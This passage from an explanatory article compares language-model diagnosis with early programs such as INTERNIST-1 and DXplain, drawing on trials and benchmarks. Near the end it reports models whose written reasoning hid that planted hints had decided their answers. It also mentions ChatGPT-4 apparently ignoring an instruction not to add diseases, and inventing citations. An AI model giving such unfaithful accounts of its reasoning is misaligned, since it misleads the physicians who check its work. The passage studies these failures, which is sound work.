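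In a 2024 randomised trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had written, scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

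In 2025 Selin Everett and colleagues tested a more structured arrangement with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the model each assessed the case, and the system then listed where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the model's assessment first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%. Clinicians did better with the model in either order than without it, but the order made no significant difference, so this trial did not settle the question the GPs' trial had left open. Showing the disagreement may have mattered more than timing, because a clinician who has to read why the model disagrees can't pass over its suggestion as easily as the paediatrician passed over the brain infection.

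When clinicians follow a program's advice more readily, wrong advice can do more harm. Also in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan help from a language model. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the model's advice on three of the six cases. Those physicians averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, although all of them had taken a course on using AI critically. The 117 diagnoses lost in the trial of Iliad and QMR had shown the same danger.

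Patients have even more trouble using these programs than clinicians do. In a trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever source they liked. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the scenarios directly, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group.

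The conversations had the same two problems that limited the early programs. Users often left out important details, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of the exchanges. Even when a model did, many users left that condition out of their final answer. All three models are now well behind the best available, and a newer one may be better at asking about missing symptoms, but the user would still have to recognise the right answer among several.

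Van Ginneken proposed in 1999 that a program should act as a "watchdog", reading the patient's record and commenting only when the physician seemed to have overlooked something. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested something close to this with OpenAI in 2025. A language model checked clinicians' notes during the visit and raised an alert when it detected a likely mistake, so clinicians didn't have to choose to consult it or enter a case twice. The study covered almost 40,000 visits. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. The study found no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards.

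## Do language models infer causes better than the early programs?

A language model is a program whose developers adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next word of books, articles and web pages well. It has no disease profiles, evoking strengths or causal network, but when a physician gives it a description of a patient, it can write a differential diagnosis with reasons for each entry. In several recent tests, language models have named the right disease more often than physicians did.

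### How a text predictor produces a differential

Given a case description, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It adds one of the more likely tokens to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose the description mentions jaundice, spider angiomata and years of heavy drinking. Textbooks and case reports often mention alcoholic hepatitis alongside these findings, so its name becomes a probable continuation. Once the model has listed that diagnosis first, it calculates the second entry from text that includes it.

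Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and, for the newer "reasoning" models, on problems whose answers a program can check. A reasoning model may write pages of working before it answers, in which it can propose a disease, compare it with a rival and drop it. Nobody programs these steps, whereas INTERNIST-1's designers wrote the rule for choosing which diseases competed.

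A language model computes the probability of the next word, which is not the probability of a disease. It may write "lupus, 70%", but it produces the 70 in the same way as every other token, without multiplying a stored prior by stored causal strengths. Any allowance it makes for how common a disease is must come from its training. Published case reports tend to describe unusual patients, which could bias a model towards rare diseases, though further training may correct this.

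Language models avoid much of what made the early programs hard to build and use because they work from text. Physicians had to translate each case into INTERNIST-1's fixed vocabulary, whereas a language model can use the admission note as written. Nobody has to write disease profiles by hand, and the model can name any disease discussed in its training text. A note can also describe when and where symptoms occurred and how severe they were. One sentence about how the pain moved is enough to distinguish Miller's patient with appendicitis from his patient with Crohn's disease.

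The model still ranks only the diseases it has written down, so the right one may be missing, as in van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument. Nobody can inspect how it attributes findings to diseases, whereas INTERNIST-1's developers could see that their program had attributed a patient's low potassium to encephalopathy. A physician can ask a language model which disease explains the potassium, but the reply is more predicted text, and the model may not have relied on that explanation when it chose the diagnosis.

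*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that a language model's output only resembles abduction. People infer fire from smoke because they know that fire causes smoke, whereas a model writes "fire" because the two words often appear together as cause and effect in its training data. That is a fair account of where the ability comes from, but much the same criticism applies to INTERNIST-1's disease profiles. Researchers can measure separately whether the answers are right.

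### Taking the discussant's place

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes Dr. CaBot, a program built to do the job of the expert at a conference case. Given the case presentation and its images, CaBot writes a differential diagnosis with citations, then makes and narrates slides. It runs on an OpenAI reasoning model, o3 or, in a later revision of the work, GPT-5.4. CaBot first retrieves two similar cases from a store of more than 6,000, as examples of how experts argue, and then makes up to 25 searches of 1.6 million abstracts.

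Five internists read 62 discussions of 31 cases, half by CaBot and half by the original experts, without knowing who had written which. They identified the writer correctly in 16 (26%). Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so the internists seem to have noticed a real difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. One credited a CaBot text with "Human speech patterns" and a physician's text with "AI speech patterns". On 22 of the cases they also rated CaBot's discussions higher for overall quality, justification, citations and how well they engaged a learner. These ratings measure how good a discussion looks to an internist, and a well-argued wrong diagnosis could earn a high one.

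Buckley and colleagues also gave CaBot the referral letters of 72 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for people whose illnesses remain unexplained after extensive investigation. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 64% of cases. In their summary, Buckley and colleagues report that it identified the working diagnosis in 69%, but this includes cases where it gave only the correct broad category. For 46 of the patients, the diagnosis it had to match was only the network's leading suggestion.

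Some letters also mentioned the diagnosis, which makes a large difference:

| Letters | Patients | Specific disease or gene named | Correct diagnosis ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not mention the diagnosis | 26 | 8 (31%) | 6 (23%) |
| The rest | 46 | 38 (83%) | 29 (63%) |
| All | 72 | 46 (64%) | 35 (49%) |

The middle row comes from subtraction, which assumes that the 26 letters were among the 72. The Calgary researchers who tested QMR avoided this problem by removing the admitting doctors' impressions from the record. Naming the disease from a letter alone in 8 of 26 such patients is still impressive, because their own doctors had investigated them at length without finding it.

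In another test, Buckley and colleagues revealed 377 conference cases in stages, and o3 improved more than GPT-4o, an older model, as findings were added. After the first stage, the correct disease was on o3's list of possible diagnoses in 27% of cases and on GPT-4o's in 24%. By the fifth stage, o3's accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 15.

### Choosing the tests as well

A published case includes the results of tests that somebody already thought to order, which helps whoever is diagnosing it. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) removes that help by turning 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations that begin with two or three sentences about the patient. A physician or program can then ask questions, order specific tests, or commit to a single diagnosis. A separate language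 model, called the gatekeeper, holds the full case and releases a finding only when asked for it.

At first the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when the published case did not include a requested test. This hinted that the test would not lead to the diagnosis, so the researchers had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and judged that none gave the diagnosis away. The simulation may still be easier than a hospital, because invented results agree with the true diagnosis by design, while real tests are sometimes wrong.

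Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diseases with probabilities, and another picks up to three tests that would best distinguish them. A "challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth doctor objects to expensive tests, and the last checks the others' work for consistency. INTERNIST-1 also tried to distinguish close rivals and began with questions that were inexpensive to answer, but it had no equivalent of the challenger.

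The researchers counted a diagnosis as correct only if acting on it would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged. Their 2025 results were:

| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO running on o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO running on o3, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

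Most of the diagnostic ability came from the underlying model. Moving from GPT-4o to o3 raised accuracy by 29 points, and the panel of five doctors added between one and seven more. The panel helped most by saving money, matching o3's accuracy for less than a third of the cost.

A later version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the hard cases. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the results depended heavily on the underlying model and that the system's gains in emergencies were limited.

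INTERNIST-1 found 58% of the major diagnoses in its own test on conference cases, but it was given the findings of a full investigation, and the test included no cases outside its knowledge base. MAI-DxO's cases were not screened in this way, and it started from a few sentences and had one chance to answer. The scoring also differed, but that is unlikely to offset such a gap in difficulty, and the advance over the early programs is large.

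The advantage over physicians is harder to judge because the participants were generalists working alone, and in practice such patients would see specialists, often several. EconoTimes notes that the researchers did not test specialist teams. The expert discussants in INTERNIST-1's test found 81% of the diagnoses, although they could see the whole case.

The simulation also avoids the difficulty that troubled the early programs most, which was diagnosing patients who have two or three diseases at once. Aberegg and colleagues found that the journal's cases nearly always have one unifying diagnosis, and Microsoft marks down answers that add an unrelated disease to the correct one. The system's 83% score therefore doesn't show how well it would diagnose patients with several diseases. Microsoft plans to test it on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

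### Emergency records and incomplete cases

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and the same Boston hospital have already tested an older model, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, on real records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that they graded diagnoses at three points, from arrival in the emergency department to hospital admission. The model matched and often outperformed the doctors. Smithsonian Magazine notes that it worked from written documentation alone. Emergency notes are messier than published cases, so this result is better evidence about practice, but a nurse or doctor had already examined the patient and decided what to write down.

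Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a Mass General Brigham study in which researchers gave 21 models 29 standard cases in stages, and medical students scored the answers against a reference manual. With complete information, the models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*. But they failed to give an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time.

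Both results can be true because a final diagnosis is one name, while an early differential should include everything the physician needs to rule out. If a list counted as a failure whenever it omitted even one disease in the manual, a high failure rate would be unsurprising. Omissions still matter. In the earlier example of chest pain, a list that named the strained muscle and left out the blood clot would usually contain the right answer, but a patient would occasionally die because of the omission.

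### Older tools against language models

*Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* (Bridges, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4 with Isabel Pro, the current version of the program that paediatricians had tried in Britain. The comparison used 201 cases, 165 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 36 from the trial of Iliad and QMR.

| | Isabel Pro | ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT-4 given Isabel's list to re-rank |
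|---|---|---|---|
| Correct disease in the first ten | 65.0% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Cases with the correct disease identified | 175 | 164 | 186 |

Isabel found the right disease in more cases, and ChatGPT-4 put it in the first ten slightly more often. The researchers said their sample was too small to establish whether the two were equivalent. Having ChatGPT-4 re-rank Isabel's list worked better than either program alone. However, ChatGPT-4 had instructions not to add diseases, yet it found the right one in 186 cases when Isabel's lists contained it in only 175. It may have added some anyway.

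ChatGPT-4 also gave different lists for the same input, whereas Isabel always returns the same one. A physician who submits a patient's case once would not see this variation. When the researchers sent ChatGPT-4 identical requests five times, the share of cases with the correct disease in the first ten stayed between 69% and 72%, but the disease's position in individual cases varied widely. In the fifth run, the correct disease kept its original position in 82 cases, rose in 63 and fell in 56, once by 48 places.

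Mass General Brigham compared ChatGPT and Gemini with DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital developed in 1984. DXplain still uses thousands of disease profiles, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Research Suggests Diagnostic Decision Support Systems More Effective at Diagnosing Disease* (2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *Traditional AI better at diagnosis* gives the results for 36 cases:

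| | DXplain | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct disease listed, with laboratory results | 72% | 64% | 58% |
| Correct disease listed, without laboratory results | 56% | 42% | 39% |

DXplain beat ChatGPT by three cases when laboratory results were included and by five when they were not. Those gaps could easily be chance, and the hospital was testing its own program. The result does show that a 40-year-old design could still compete with the chatbots available then. But both comparisons came out in the first half of 2025 and used models well behind today's best. In Microsoft's simulation, GPT-4o scored 49% and o3 scored 79%, which suggests how quickly such results go out of date.

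Mass General Brigham suggests having a language model pick the findings out of a doctor's notes and the older program rank the diseases. This would remove the slow data entry while letting a physician trace the ranking back to stored weights. The combined system would still have the older program's limited knowledge base.

### Had the models already read the cases?

INTERNIST-1's developers chose cases from 1969 partly because the cases were new to the program. Outsiders can't be sure that test cases are new to a language model, because AI companies don't publish their training data. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that the data may include some of the conference cases and their answers. They found similar accuracy on newer cases, which were probably not in the training data.

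Nori and colleagues similarly held back the 56 most recent of their 304 cases, from 2024 and 2025, while they developed the system. Many of these appeared after the training cutoffs of the models in the 2025 study. This precaution protects less with newer models, since the training data of a model trained in 2026 could include all 304 cases.

Memorisation alone can't explain all of these results. A model that had memorised a case would often recognise it from the opening, yet o3's list contained the right disease in only 27% of cases at the first stage. The emergency records are also less likely to have been memorised, because hospitals do not publish them. However, a model may have learned what the journal's puzzles are like. If the answer is nearly always one unusual disease that explains all the findings, a program that guesses accordingly will do better on the puzzles than in a clinic.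 Many physicians also know this about the journal's cases, so it affects the comparison with them less than it affects the accuracy figure itself.

### Tests of abduction itself

Other researchers have tested abduction more generally, mostly with puzzles and everyday stories. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) surveyed this work and tested 11 models on nine datasets. Some tasks required the models to generate hypotheses, and others required them to choose among hypotheses.

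GPT-5.4, the best model in the survey, was tested on DDXPlus, a dataset of simulated patients. When it ranked a given set of diseases, it put the correct one first in 80% of cases and in the top three in 98.7%. When it had to name the diseases itself, its three suggestions included the correct one in only 63% of cases. Strict matching of disease names may explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

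This weakness is nearly the reverse of INTERNIST-1's. That program rarely missed a disease in its knowledge base but considered many unsuitable ones. A language model writes a short list and ranks it well, but may leave out the right disease. If that is generally true, an older program's long list would be a useful supplement, which may be why ChatGPT-4 did best when it started from Isabel's list.

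*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a larger collection from a second group with the same lead researcher, tested eight models on 50 examples from each of 27 existing datasets. In one dataset, ART, the model is given two observations, such as a woman parking her bicycle in the morning and walking home in the evening, and supplies or chooses an event that connects them. The models averaged 84.5% when they chose among given explanations and 38.2% when they wrote their own.

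The gap looks dramatic partly because a written explanation counted as correct only if it agreed with a reference answer. If the reference answer is that someone stole the bicycle, a model that suggests a flat tyre is marked wrong, even though its explanation is also good. In the earlier survey, judges who compared GPT-5.4's explanations for ART with human ones preferred the model's 71% of the time. The diagnosis data are better evidence of a real gap, because each patient has a particular disease.

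Models also tend to do worse at abduction than at deduction. *Wiring the 'Why'* collected results from three earlier studies and found a median accuracy of 80% for deduction and 42.5% for abduction, though the datasets differed. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two more directly, using short arguments like the one about Mr Jones and his bumps. GPT and Llama models again did worse on the abductive versions.

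In this field, comparisons between models and people quickly go out of date. In the survey, the best model solved 43% of a set of detective puzzles, and the average person solved 47%. Seven months later, the best model in AbductionBench scored 73% on a sample of the same puzzles.

The medical scores in AbductionBench are lower than Microsoft's 83%. The best model named the diagnosis in 66% of written case reports. On three tasks in which the model had to question a simulated patient or examiner before naming the disease, the best scores were 40%, 44% and 58%. But four of the eight models were small enough for the researchers to run themselves, and the researchers turned off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning for the interactive tasks. With 50 cases per task, a score can also be off by more than ten points either way. On the interactive version of DDXPlus, one of the smallest models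 came first with 44% and one of the strongest scored 22%, which suggests that the task measured something other than diagnostic ability. Its simulated patient answered by searching a stored questionnaire for matching words, so a sensible question worded differently from the questionnaire might have got a useless reply.

AbductionBench's most relevant result for diagnosis comes from a task in which the model had to identify the group behind a series of cyberattacks. It received 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and named a suspect after each turn. In 314 of 400 runs, it named the same suspect every time. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. The model's earlier answers stayed in its input, which may have encouraged it to repeat them.

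QMR's users had shown the same attachment to their first diagnoses. A medical system built to resist this attachment may not show it, and MAI-DxO includes a challenger for that purpose. Still, the pattern suggests that a physician with a new test result might do better to start a new conversation with all the findings than to continue a long one.

*LLMs can see the smoke but not the fire* (2026), by Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, separates noticing a fault from explaining it. In their test, called Elenchos, a program corrupts the core, or kernel, of a system. The model probes the system to find out whether the kernel is corrupted and which changes, from a fixed list, were responsible. Models detect that something is wrong more readily than they find the cause. Several changes can be at work together, as several diseases can in one patient, so the task resembles INTERNIST-1's problem of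 attribution more closely than a journal puzzle does. But the model still chooses from a fixed list, in an artificial system where every fault has an exact cause, conditions that are rare in medicine.

### Can a physician trust the written reasoning?

A language model's explanation resembles the audit trail that INTERNIST-1 provided but differs from it in kind. Salimi and colleagues treat the reasoning in AbductionBench as output rather than as a record of how the model reached its answer. They note that a correct answer does not show that the model considered the alternatives or used the evidence.

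Their results give some reasons for the caution. Asking for written reasoning helped when the answer had to be derived through a chain of facts, but often hurt when the model had to come up with an explanation freely. Within a dataset, answers with longer reasoning were less accurate, perhaps because harder cases take more reasoning. They also tested a commercial system called Jev, which chooses among given answers without writing any explanation. On short everyday problems, it did about as well as the best language models. On the diagnosis dataset, it scored 51% while the best model scored 75%, so lengthy cases seem to need more than a quick choice.

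Stronger evidence comes from an experiment at Anthropic, where Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions. When a model changed its answer to match a hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In the remaining cases, the model gave other reasons for an answer that the hint had produced. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but the experiment shows that a fluent justification can omit what determined the answer.

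This could happen in medicine with referral letters. Suppose a letter says a previous doctor wondered about lupus. A model that names lupus will probably cite the rash and painful joints, and its explanation might read the same if the doctor's remark had determined the answer. The physician would then take the model's opinion as independent support for the earlier doctor's guess. Removing earlier diagnoses from the text before consulting the model is a simple precaution.

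Citations are easier to check, and they have often been wrong. When Bridges and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 support its diagnoses with references, it gave 201, of which 70 were correct, 91 contained errors and 40 did not exist. Letting a model search the literature helps. Buckley and colleagues tested whether models could find the article behind a clinical claim. CaBot, which can search, included the right article among ten suggestions 54% of the time, compared with 27% for o3 without a search tool.

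A physician can check what a model wrote without knowing how it reached its answer. If it attributes vomited blood to portal hypertension, she can find out whether the patient has varices. If it cites an article, she can look it up. Unresolved contradictions may be another warning sign. In AbductionBench, reasoning that ended in a wrong answer contained more of them from its first steps. These checks can expose a bad argument for a disease the model listed, but they won't reveal a disease it left out, such as a bleeding ulcer.
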